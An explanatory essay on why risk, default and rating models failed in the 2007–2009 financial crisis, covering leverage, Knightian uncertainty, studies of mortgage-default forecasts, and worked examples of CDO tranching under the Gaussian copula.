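# Why financial models struggled in the 2007–2009 crisis, and how policymakers acted when they could not trust theory

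## The crisis and the models in use before it

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with losses on American home loans and became the most severe since the Great Depression. A deep recession came with it. *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, by the economist John Weinberg, reports that US house prices fell by more than a fifth between early 2007 and mid-2011, and that national output fell by 4.3%. Unemployment rose from 5% in December 2007 to a peak of 10% in October 2009, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession*. In the years before the crisis, banks, rating agencies and central banks relied on quantitative models, which gave them little warning. Economists still disagree about why, and about what officials should do in an emergency once they stop trusting their models.

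### From the first mortgage losses to the recovery

On February 7, 2007, HSBC announced larger losses than it had expected on US subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. It was the first major bank to do so, and few people paid attention, according to CNNMoney's *Subprime crisis* (2008). New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy on April 2.

*Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008*, by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2009), describes the events that followed. In June 2007 two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns had trouble meeting their lenders' demands for cash. In July investors began to avoid short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans, and IKB, a small German bank that had promised to support such debt, needed a €3.5 billion rescue. On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals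 from three funds because it could not value their holdings. Banks became wary of lending to each other, and the European Central Bank provided them with €95 billion in overnight loans. Soon afterwards Northern Rock suffered the first British bank run in more than a century.

The US economy entered recession in December 2007. In March 2008 Bear Stearns lost its short-term funding within days, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy it. The worst weeks came that September (dates from the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision*, 2012). On September 7 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that packaged a large share of US mortgages for investors. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to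 the insurer AIG, and shares in the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated almost like a bank account, fell below a dollar.

Officials then acted on a much larger scale. On October 14 the US Treasury announced it would use its new rescue fund to buy capital in banks. In November the Federal Reserve started buying mortgage securities in bulk, and in December it cut its main interest rate almost to zero. A $787 billion stimulus package became law on February 17, 2009. Later that month regulators announced a stress test, which estimated each large bank's losses and remaining capital in a specified bad scenario. They published the results on May 7. The recession ended in June 2009, though unemployment kept rising until the autumn.

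### A small balance sheet

To create a mortgage-backed security, a lender or bank pools home loans, sells claims on the pool, and passes the borrowers' payments on to the buyers. Often it divides the claims into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are wiped out. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, divides a pool of debts in the same way, and sometimes those debts are themselves tranches from other deals. Selling loans this way was supposed to move risk out of the banks, but much of it stayed because, as Brunnermeier points out, banks were among the most active buyers.

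A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns, its assets, against the money that paid for them. Part of that money is debt. The rest is the owners' own capital, or equity, which takes any loss first. Leverage is assets divided by equity. Brunnermeier's example is an investor who buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of its own money:

| $ million | At the start | After prices fall 5% | After selling to restore leverage |
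|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Debt | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Equity | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Leverage | 10 | 19 | 10 |

A 5% fall in prices halves the equity because the debt stays at $90 million. To get leverage back to 10, the investor has to sell $45 million of assets, nine times the original loss. The last column assumes that all $45 million can be sold at the current price, which makes the outcome look better than it would be in a fire sale, when many firms have to sell similar assets at once and get less than those assets would fetch in an orderly market.

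Much of the firms' debt came due too soon for them to wait for prices to recover. In a repo, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, so the deal works as a short loan with the security as collateral. The lender advances less than the security is worth (90 against 100, say) and, when the loan comes due, can ask for a wider margin or decline to renew. The share of investment banks' assets financed with overnight repo roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007.

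### Four families of model

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Four types of such models matter for the crisis.

Default forecasts estimate how many borrowers will stop paying. Lenders used them to decide whom to lend to and on what terms, and investors used them to value pools of loans. Such forecasts were in use well before the crisis. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of US national banks, withdraws guidance on credit-scoring models that dates from 1997.

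Rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, used a second family of models to grade whole pools. They had to decide how thick the junior tranches must be for the senior one to carry the top grade, AAA. The answer depended heavily on default correlation, meaning how strongly borrowers in a pool tend to default together. The grade mattered because some pension and money market funds could buy only AAA debt.

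Banks' risk managers relied on Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability, such as on 1% of days. They used it to limit traders' positions and, under the regulators' rules, to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

Central banks used models of the whole economy, mainly dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, to make forecasts and weigh interest-rate decisions. *Why they crashed too*, an *Economist* column on the work of the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon, points out that the forecasts are only good while the economy keeps fluctuating around the same averages as before.

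The first three families also depended on each other. An agency needs a view of defaults before it can rate a pool. Philippe Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, describes how the Swiss bank UBS took the ratings as given and measured the risk of its AAA mortgage tranches as if they were ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Basel II, the international capital rules that took effect in Europe in January 2007, also tied capital to ratings. So a mistaken belief about house prices could affect a bank's capital even if nobody at the bank had forecast house prices. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should look for cases where several models share an assumption and go wrong together.

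### Risk, uncertainty and not knowing the model

A VaR figure is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not, usually because the case is too unusual to group with others. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, give roulette as an example of risk and the chance of peace in the Middle East within five years as an example of uncertainty.

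Most of finance lies somewhere between the two, and Lo and Mueller describe this middle ground with three casinos. The first is honest and posts its odds. The second is honest but doesn't post them, so a patient gambler has to learn them by watching. The third may or may not be honest and occasionally changes its rules without notice, so the gambler can't work out the odds just by watching longer. Lo and Mueller use the third casino to illustrate model uncertainty, in which several models fit the record and more than one of them may be producing it.

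In his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Lars Peter Hansen (2013) further divides uncertainty into three kinds. Risk is the randomness that remains once an analyst accepts a particular model. Ambiguity is not knowing which of a family of models to use. Misspecification is the possibility that every model in the family has left something out. An analyst can handle ambiguity by comparing the candidate models, but misspecification is harder to handle because the right model is not among them.

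US house prices had not fallen nationwide since the Second World War. If such falls happened once every fifty years on average, a sixty-year stretch without one would still occur about 30% of the time, so the postwar record was weak evidence that the danger was negligible. The 30% figure also holds only if the odds stayed constant, but the run-up in prices before 2006 had no precedent in the US data.

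Knight noticed that people tend to express their opinions as odds even when they face a one-off case. Banks did this with great confidence. Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of "economic capital" at the end of 2007, the cushion it thought would cover a year's losses with 99.98% confidence. Taken literally, this means losses should exceed the cushion in one year out of 5,000. Jorion doubts that anybody could have known the capital needed to within several billion euros.

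Lo and Mueller argue that when quantitative models in economics fail, it is almost always because someone applied a method suited to one level of uncertainty to a problem at another. They are probably right, but this explanation is broad enough to fit nearly any failure after the fact, so sorting the actual losses is more informative.

### Known knowns, known unknowns, unknown unknowns

Jorion did this sorting in a lecture in April 2009, borrowing his labels from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary.

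Known knowns are losses that a correct risk system had allowed for. The S&P 500 index of US shares fell by 38% in 2008, less than the 43% that US shares lost in 1931. A portfolio built to move half as much as the market should have lost about 19% in 2008. If it did, its risk had been measured correctly, and the managers had chosen that exposure and were unlucky. René Stulz (2008) argues in *Risk management failures* that a large loss alone does not prove that risk management failed. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three trading days a year, but at UBS they did so on 29 days in 2007, far too many to put down to bad luck.

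Known unknowns are gaps that risk managers knew about, or should have. Model risk is the largest group. Some systems left out a risk factor. A trader might buy a company's bond together with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults, and treat the pair as nearly riskless. Most banks' systems tied both to the same risk factor, so they showed no risk from a gap between the two prices, and in 2008 that gap widened sharply. Other systems had the right factors but estimated them poorly, for example by measuring share volatility over 2005 and 2006, an unusually quiet period. A third fault was replacing a complicated position with a simpler one that behaves differently. Jorion's example is the treatment of mortgage tranches at UBS.

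Liquidity risk covers both the price drop that a big sale causes and the chance that a firm cannot renew its borrowing, as happened to IKB's vehicle in July 2007. Bankers and regulators understood the danger, but the Basel rules set no formal capital charge against it because nobody had a simple way to measure it.

Counterparty risk, the danger that the firm on the other side of a contract fails, is harder to classify. Jorion lists it among the known unknowns in his abstract but discusses it under the unknown unknowns in the body of the lecture. Either classification is defensible, because a bank can look up what Lehman owes it but not what Lehman owes everybody else, or which of the bank's other trading partners would fail if Lehman did. Jorion himself describes this wider problem as Knightian uncertainty.

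Unknown unknowns are changes that hardly anyone had put in a scenario. Regulators suddenly restricted short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, which wrecked hedges that depended on it. The industry's structure also changed when Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won approval to become bank holding companies on September 21, 2008. Jorion thinks such conversions made the industry cut its borrowing faster. He blames known unknowns for the failures at some firms, and unknown unknowns for most of what went wrong with risk models in 2008.

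That verdict is a little too generous to the modelers. Whether a risk was unknown depends on who was looking, and a run on firms that borrowed overnight is harder to call unforeseeable than a ban on short selling.

### Two diagnoses

One account of the failure is that the models were basically sound but people fed them bad assumptions. Brunnermeier offers evidence that investors and rating agencies relied on a history of low mortgage defaults and only regional falls in house prices, which made a pool of mortgages from across the country look safer than it was. Jorion cites a stronger version from the economist Gunter Löffler, who found that the range of forecasts from standard statistical models of US house prices would have included the actual fall. If so, managers could have seen the risk with existing tools but did not act on it. The remedy would be data covering a longer period, harsher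 scenarios, and incentives for managers to use them.

The rival account is that the models left out how market participants affect one another. Brunnermeier also provides evidence for this. Mortgage losses came to several hundred billion dollars, while US shares lost about $8 trillion in the year from October 2007. The comparison is rough, since share prices also fell because investors expected a recession, but the gap needs explaining. In the balance sheet above, the investor's own sales push prices down and cause losses for everyone else who holds the same assets. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create by reacting. A bank that assumes market prices don't depend on participants' actions will miss this risk, however good its data on its own loans.

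Every model is unrealistic, so pointing this out is not a useful criticism. Hansen thinks the criticism worth making is that a model missed something essential to the question at hand. This can be checked fairly directly by running a 2006 model with the path that house prices actually followed and seeing whether it produces losses of about the right size. If it does, the error was in the inputs, but if the losses are still far too small, the model's structure is missing something.

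Default correlation was an input to the rating models, and its value was set too low. The models themselves may also have been at fault, because one default can cause another, and Jorion notes that standard models could not account for the clustering of defaults even before 2007. A higher correlation might therefore have produced a more accurate rating without capturing why borrowers defaulted together.

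## Forecasting mortgage defaults and house prices

In late 2008 four Federal Reserve economists tested whether pre-crisis default models would have forecast the wave of foreclosures if given the right house prices (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues 2009, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*). They imagined a mortgage analyst in early 2005 who had only the data available then but knew the next three years of house prices. The analyst would have forecast a large rise in foreclosures, though smaller than the actual rise.

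### From one loan to a pool of loans

A default model starts with the options of a borrower who can no longer pay. If the home is worth more than the debt, the borrower does better to sell or refinance than to lose it, so foreclosure is rare. If the home is worth less, a sale won't repay the loan, and a lost job or a divorce can end in foreclosure. Mortgage analysts called the combination of a personal setback and little or no home equity the "double trigger."

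The most important input is therefore the loan-to-value ratio, the debt as a share of the home's value. The lender knows it on the day of the loan. After that the analyst has to update it with a local house-price index. In one of their models Gerardi and colleagues measured a homeowner's equity as

equity = (1 + g − L) / L

where L is the original loan-to-value ratio and g is the change in local prices since the purchase. For a buyer who borrowed 90% of the price, a 10% rise in prices gives (1.10 − 0.90) / 0.90, or equity worth 22% of the debt. A 20% fall gives −11%, and the owner is "underwater".

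The model then estimates each loan's probability of default and of prepayment in each month. Prepayment means the borrower sells or refinances and the lender gets its money back. Statisticians call this a competing-risks model, because a loan that prepays can no longer default. The model multiplies a baseline probability for a loan of that age by factors for the borrower's credit score, the paperwork, the interest rate, local unemployment and the current loan-to-value ratio. In estimates for Massachusetts, buying with a subprime loan multiplied the risk of foreclosure by 7.3, and unemployment one standard deviation above average multiplied it by 1.1, so a subprime buyer facing that level of unemployment had about eight times the baseline risk.

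Adding up these probabilities across the pool gives the share of loans that will default. If lenders recover half of what defaulting borrowers owe, a pool in which a third of the debt goes to foreclosure loses about 17% of its principal. Falling house prices increase losses by making default more likely and by stopping people from refinancing, which keeps weak loans in the pool for longer.

### Sensitivity and the path of prices

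Gerardi and colleagues split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. df/dp measures how sensitive foreclosures are to prices, and dp/dt measures how prices change over time. Getting df/dp wrong meant the default model was bad, but an analyst who got dp/dt wrong may have put a bad house-price forecast into a good default model.

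The equation leaves out everything else that changed, most importantly lending standards, which had loosened. Loans that covered at least 90% of the home's value, or came with a second mortgage, grew from roughly 10% of new subprime lending in 2000 to over half in 2006. The share of subprime loans that defaulted within a year doubled, from 4.60% of those made in 1999–2004 to 9.28% of those made in 2005–2006. Yet when the economists fitted a model to the earlier loans and applied it to the later ones, it predicted a default rate of only 4.55%, so the features that investors could see in the data didn't explain the increase.

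Nicholas Souleles, who discussed the paper at its presentation, thought it understated the role of lending standards. The model allowed for only a few combinations of risky features, and a low credit score together with missing paperwork may raise the risk of default by more than their separate effects multiplied.

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, found that 84% of borrowers who lost their homes in 2007–2010 owed the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Only 12% owed more. These figures are evidence against another popular explanation for the defaults, which blamed adjustable-rate loans whose payments jumped after two years.

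### Forecasts from 2004 data

For their main test, Gerardi and colleagues fitted a default model to national data, also used by the industry, on subprime loans from 2000 to 2004. They then gave the model the actual path of house prices, unemployment, interest rates and oil prices. It predicted that 9.3% of the loans made in 2005 would default within three years, against 7.9% of those made in 2004. The model was right that the 2005 loans would default more often, but the actual gap was far wider, because the 2004 loans defaulted less often than predicted and the 2005 loans more often.

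Part of the problem was that these data track loans rather than borrowers. A borrower who refinances twice and then loses the home appears as two successful loans and one failed loan. Property deeds in Massachusetts let the economists follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. The deeds also went back to 1990, so they covered most of a regional bust in which the state's house prices fell by more than 20%. For people who bought with subprime loans, the table shows the share of actual foreclosures up to the end of 2007 that the deed-based model predicted.

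| Years used to fit the model | Homes bought in 2004 | Homes bought in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004, with the earlier bust | A little over half | One-third |
| 2000–2004, rising prices only | About 85% | 63% |

Oddly, the model estimated without data from a housing bust made better forecasts than the one that included it. Few people bought homes with subprime loans in the 1990s (most such loans refinanced an older one), so the longer record made subprime buyers look safer than they were. In their conclusion, the economists recommend using records from a region with a past bust to improve the forecast. Their results support this only weakly, since adding the bust years made the forecasts worse.

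A model fitted to rising prices can forecast the effect of falling prices only by extending a curve. The economists assumed a curve that gets steeper as equity shrinks, and its slope among owners with a little equity turned out to be a fair guide to owners with none. Souleles objected that nobody in 2005 could have known which curve would work. The economists similarly admit that an analyst who wanted a reassuring number could have found a version of the model that gave one. Still, an ordinary model given the right prices would have predicted serious trouble, though it would have missed more than a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers.

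### What the analysts wrote

Gerardi and colleagues also read what analysts at JPMorgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers had written about subprime loans between 2004 and 2006. The most striking report, dated August 15, 2005, came from Lehman, as Foote and colleagues later disclosed. It gave five scenarios for a pool of new subprime loans:

| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
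|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

In the meltdown case, house prices fell 5% a year for three years, or about 14% in total, and then recovered. Gerardi and colleagues' list of scenarios gives the rates as −5% for three years followed by +5%. Lehman's table in Foote and colleagues, who describe the rate as annualized, does the same. However, Gerardi and colleagues' introduction describes the case as a 5% fall over the life of the deal.

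In late 2008 the ABX index, which tracks the cost of insuring subprime securities against default, implied a loss of 18.3% on a deal of this kind. By early 2012 the forecast had risen to about 22%. A figure above Lehman's 17.1% makes sense, because house prices fell by more than 14% and didn't start rising again on schedule. Lehman's analysts had estimated the sensitivity of losses to house prices about correctly three years in advance.

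They gave the meltdown a 5% probability and did not discuss its consequences. The probability-weighted average of the five losses is 6.0%, barely above the base case, so the worst scenario hardly affected the average.

JPMorgan's analysts found a similar relationship by comparing cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen only 6% since the loans were made, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%, 2% were behind. Extending that pattern to a 20% fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35%, and the actual rate on comparable deals in 2008 was 39%. Yet JPMorgan kept reporting signs of "stabilization" in house prices into the spring of 2007. Its November 2007 report on house prices was titled "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September".

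The rating agency Standard & Poor's was the exception. It badly underestimated how much falling house prices would increase mortgage losses, and this affected the ratings of mortgage securities. In September 2005 it tested a scenario with house prices falling 30% for half the homes in a pool and 10% for the rest. This was harsher than Lehman's scenario, but S&P forecast lifetime losses of only 5.8%. Analysts at one of the five banks objected that this was less than half their own figure.

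Published reports may not fully reveal what people believed. The economist Deborah Lucas, the paper's other discussant, pointed out that banks use research to sell securities, and that reporting a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advising investors not to buy them. She thought many investors knew about the danger and invested anyway. As evidence, she noted that the extra interest investors demanded on risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average by 2004.

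Foote and colleagues reply, in effect, by listing who lost money. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own savings into the bank's subprime funds. Foote and colleagues also cite research showing that managers who worked in securitization were no less likely than other people to buy a house at the peak. This is good evidence against the idea that insiders knew a crash was coming. It is weaker evidence against Lucas, because people also lose money on gambles they understood, especially if they collect several years of bonuses before the bad year.

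### Could a model have forecast the fall?

One bank told its clients in December 2005 that "the risk of a national decline of home prices appears remote", because average prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. A month earlier, analysts at another bank had pointed out that such claims about past prices were true only before adjusting for inflation. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, tested what a risk manager with a standard statistical model and no special knowledge of housing would have concluded in mid-2005.

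His basic model has one equation:

y(t) = a + ρ · y(t−1) + ε(t)

In Löffler's model, the change in house prices this quarter, y(t), equals a constant a plus a fraction ρ of last quarter's change plus a random shock ε(t). A high ρ means that booms and slumps tend to continue. Löffler estimated a and ρ from past data, simulated 100,000 possible paths to the third quarter of 2008, and picked out the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%. He chose these cutoffs because banks claimed to prepare for events of about that rarity. The Basel II rules, for instance, used the worst 0.1% of annual credit losses.

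Löffler began with the Case/Shiller national index, which went back to 1987, but the resulting forecasts were useless as a warning. Even in the 0.1% scenario, prices flattened and fell only slightly after three years. But the estimate of ρ was 0.918, so close to 1 that a standard test could not rule out ever-accelerating prices. Löffler argues that a careful risk manager would therefore have distrusted the model and looked for a longer record. An index from the federal housing regulator OFHEO went back to 1975. Adjusted for inflation, it gave a ρ of 0.527 and much worse scenarios, with the 1% case ending 2% below the level prices actually reached in late 2008. A model that let the size of the shocks vary over time put the 1% case 14% below the actual level.

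Löffler concludes that the tools worked and that either risk managers didn't use them or their bosses overruled them, but the evidence is a little weaker than that suggests. A manager who looked only at the better-known index would have seen no danger. With prices not adjusted for inflation, the basic model's 1% case ended 0.3% above the actual level, so it was slightly too mild. The comparison also stops in the third quarter of 2008, while US house prices kept falling until 2011.

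In Löffler's basic model, a fall in house prices as bad as the actual one had a probability of somewhat more than 1%. Lehman's 5% estimate used a different measure of prices, but by this standard it was, if anything, too high. The analysts' odds may therefore have been reasonable. It is still hard to justify that banks which said they could survive a one-in-a-thousand year were unprepared for a scenario that one of them had given a 5% chance.

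The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before, did not use such a model. According to Foote and colleagues, his team noticed that house prices had risen 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. Prices would have to fall almost 40% to return to the old trend. He bet against subprime deals and made $15 billion, but the same comparison would have looked just as alarming a year or two earlier, when prices still had further to rise.

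### When lenders stop asking

The findings so far are fairly favorable to the default model itself, but Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) are much more critical of it in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, a draft of a paper published in 2015. They studied subprime loans that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. They distinguish hard from soft information about a borrower. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to document and pass on. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking around, for example that the applicant's employer is about to close or that the appraiser has inflated the home's value.

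A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to pay for soft information, but that reason disappears if it sells them, because the buyer can't verify the extra work and won't pay for it. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Eighty have a 5% chance of default, and the other twenty, whom only an interview would reveal, have a 30% chance. If the lender interviews everyone and rejects the twenty, its default rate is 5%. If it skips the interviews and lends to all 100, the rate is 10%, even though the model's inputs for each borrower are the same in both cases.

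The data fit this story. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained nearly 50%, which suggests that lenders were setting rates almost entirely by the numbers they could pass on. Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders sold fewer of them, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as loan sales grew. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, the people an interview would have revealed most about, and smaller for loans with full paperwork. As a check, the economists also fitted and tested the model using only loans from the early period, and the errors averaged about zero.

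This is a case of the Lucas critique, named after a different Lucas, the economist Robert Lucas. He argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one set of rules can break down when the rules change, because people change their behavior in response. He was writing about economic policy, but the same reasoning applies to mortgage lending. The measured link between a credit score and default depended partly on lenders turning away the worst applicants with that score, and it no longer held once they stopped. More data from the old period would not have helped. Capital rules that rely on such models have the same weakness.

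Rajan and colleagues disagree with Gerardi and colleagues less than it first appears. Rajan and colleagues found that their model predicted too few defaults even for loans made in 2001–2004, while house prices were rising, so prices cannot be the whole explanation. But when they updated the model each year and added the actual change in house prices, the error fell by about half. Gerardi and colleagues' Massachusetts model, even with actual prices, missed more than a third of the foreclosures among 2005 buyers. In both studies, therefore, house prices explain a large part of the defaults but leave another large part unexplained. The two teams also fitted their models to data from different years. Data through 2004 already include several years of heavy loan sales, so a model fitted to them reflected part of the change in lenders' behavior.

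Gerardi and colleagues accept that hidden deterioration in lending could account for the part they could not explain. So could a poorly estimated relationship between house prices and foreclosures, and they knew of no research that had separated the two. Their data do contain some sign of hidden risk. Loans recorded at exactly 80% of the home's value defaulted more often than loans just above or below that level, probably because many of those borrowers had taken out a second mortgage that the records missed.

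The main disagreement is about why lenders stopped asking borrowers for soft information. Foote and colleagues point out that lenders had sold mortgages for decades, and that sellers disclosed which loans lacked proof of income. Investors bought those loans anyway because they expected house prices to keep rising, in which case the home would cover the debt whoever the borrower was. On this view, optimism about prices made soft information seem worthless whether or not the lender meant to sell the loan. Rajan and colleagues adjust for house prices, but this does not settle the matter because they use what prices did after the loan was made, not what lenders expected. The pattern in their prediction errors does favor their account somewhat. Under either explanation, a model fitted to older loans would have predicted too few defaults.

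### Foreclosures push prices down

Foreclosures also affect house prices, which the discussion so far has taken as given. They put more homes up for sale, which lowers prices and pushes more owners underwater. Suppose a shock lowers prices by 10% and the resulting foreclosures lower them by another 2%. If each further round is also a fifth the size of the one before, the total fall is 10% / (1 − 0.2), or 12.5%. If each round is instead half the size of the one before, the total is 20%.

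The size of each round depends on how strongly prices affect foreclosures, multiplied by how strongly foreclosures affect prices. This complicates the split between df/dp and dp/dt, because borrowers with small down payments are more sensitive to prices, and lending to more of them also deepens any fall in prices. The looser lending of 2005 and 2006 may therefore have mattered more than a calculation that holds prices fixed can show. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether lending standards moved house prices.

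They do protect their estimate of df/dp from the feedback, because most of the differences in equity in their data are between owners in the same area at the same time. Two neighbors face the same local market and the same nearby foreclosures, but one who bought in 2005 with no down payment has far less equity than one who bought in 2000. Comparing them isolates the effect of equity on foreclosure.

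The economists' default forecasts used the house prices that actually occurred, which already reflected any effect of foreclosures. An accurate forecast made this way shows that the default equation was sound, but not that any model in 2005 would have predicted those prices. Löffler's simulations have a similar limit, because they include feedback only as strong as in the downturns since 1975, before subprime lending existed on this scale. Mortgage losses also damaged the financial system, and the resulting crisis lowered house prices and put borrowers out of work. Souleles thought this wider feedback was even harder to forecast.

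## Rating pools of mortgage debt

A default forecast gives the average loss on a pool of loans. To grade a senior tranche, a rating agency also needs the chance of a loss far above that average. This chance depends on default correlation, which barely matters when an agency grades one company at a time. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that roughly 60% of structured securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The agencies had a large financial stake in these ratings. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products.

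### Two bonds, two tranches

Coval and colleagues start with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A fund buys both bonds and sells two $1 claims on them. The senior claim pays unless both bonds default, and the junior claim pays only if neither does. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior claim fails 19% of the time. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, so the senior claim is no safer than a single bond.

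Between these extremes, the chance that both bonds default is

P(both) = p² + c · p(1 − p)

where p is each bond's default probability and c is the default correlation. With c = 0.2 the senior claim fails 2.8% of the time and the junior claim 17.2%. The two figures add up to 20% whatever c is, so correlation leaves the pool's expected loss alone and only changes who bears it. An agency that sets c too low makes the senior claim look too safe and the junior claim too risky.

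With three independent bonds and three claims, the failure rates are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds. Pooling junior claims can create more safe claims. If the junior claims from two separate two-bond funds each fail 19% of the time, a new senior claim on a pool of the two fails only 3.6% of the time. Bankers call a CDO built from other CDOs' tranches a CDO-squared. Its senior claim is safer than the original bonds only because the two funds fail independently.

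### The one-factor copula

A pool of 100 bonds contains 4,950 pairs, and even a full list of pairwise correlations wouldn't determine the chance that thirty bonds default at once. To calculate that chance, the rating agencies used the Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, and "Gaussian" refers to the normal distribution, or bell curve. *The Past as Prologue* (Heitfield 2009) describes the simplest version, which has a single factor common to all borrowers.

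It begins by giving each borrower a hidden score for financial health:

Y = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · U

M is a shock that affects all borrowers, usually interpreted as the state of the economy, and U is a shock that affects only the individual borrower. They are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve), and the square roots ensure that Y has the same distribution. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two borrowers' hidden scores.

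A borrower defaults if Y falls below a threshold. Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For borrowers to default with probability p, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p), which is −1.645 when p is 5%.

Now suppose the common shock turns out to be m. Only the borrowers' own luck is left, and in a very large pool individual luck averages out. The share of the pool that defaults is then

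Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · m) / √(1 − ρ) )

Take p = 5% and m = −2, a bad shock (one this bad or worse has a probability of 2.3%). With ρ = 0.2 the expression in brackets comes to −0.84, and about 20% of the borrowers default. With ρ = 0.5 it comes to −0.33, and about 37% default. Other shocks give the following default rates:

| Common shock m | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average conditions) | 5% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
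| −1 | 5% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| −2 | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| −3 | 5% | 37% | 75% |

The default rate in every column averages 5% over all possible shocks. But in average conditions the most correlated pool has the fewest defaults, so an analyst who has seen only calm years could easily mistake it for the safest.

The last step is to convert defaults into tranche losses. Suppose lenders recover half of what defaulting borrowers owe and the senior tranche takes only losses above 12% of the pool. At m = −2, the pool with ρ = 0.2 loses 10%, so the senior tranche loses nothing. The pool with ρ = 0.5 loses almost 19%, enough to reach the senior tranche. Over all shocks, the probability that the senior tranche loses money is 1.2% with ρ = 0.2 and 5.3% with ρ = 0.5. Real pools contain loans of different sizes and qualities, so the agencies used random draws instead of the formula. Standard & Poor's reported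 in 2001 that its program could run 100,000 scenarios on a PC in about two and a half minutes.

Latent correlation differs from the default correlation c in the two-bond example. When p is 5%, a latent correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.06, and a latent correlation of 0.5 to about 0.20. Even at a latent correlation of 0.5, one borrower's default raises a second borrower's chance of default from 5% to just 24%. Someone who confuses the two correlations will badly misjudge the risk of a senior tranche.

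### Small errors, large downgrades

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each to see how much errors in the inputs matter. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half the face value of those that defaulted. In each pool, the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. Bonds in the same pool tended to default together, but the pools were independent. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO and divided it into tranches at the same points. They graded every tranche by comparing its simulated default rate with the historical rates the agency Fitch used for corporate bonds.

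The underlying bonds would have earned BB+, just below investment grade. Slicing the pools turned 88% of the money into AAA debt. The middle tranches got BBB−, the lowest investment grade, yet after the second round of slicing all but the bottom 6% of the new CDO was AAA as well. The economists then changed one assumption at a time:

| Tranche | Starting grade | Correlation setting doubled | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
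|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pools, middle | BBB− | BB− | B+ | CCC |
| Original pools, senior | AAA | A+ | AAA | A+ |
| Second CDO, middle | AAA | B+ | BBB− | Below the scale |
| Second CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% lowers the underlying bonds by only two grades, to BB−, but lowers the second CDO's middle tranche from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, that tranche loses half of its expected payment. The second CDO's senior tranche still looks safe at 10% but falls to B− at 12.5%.

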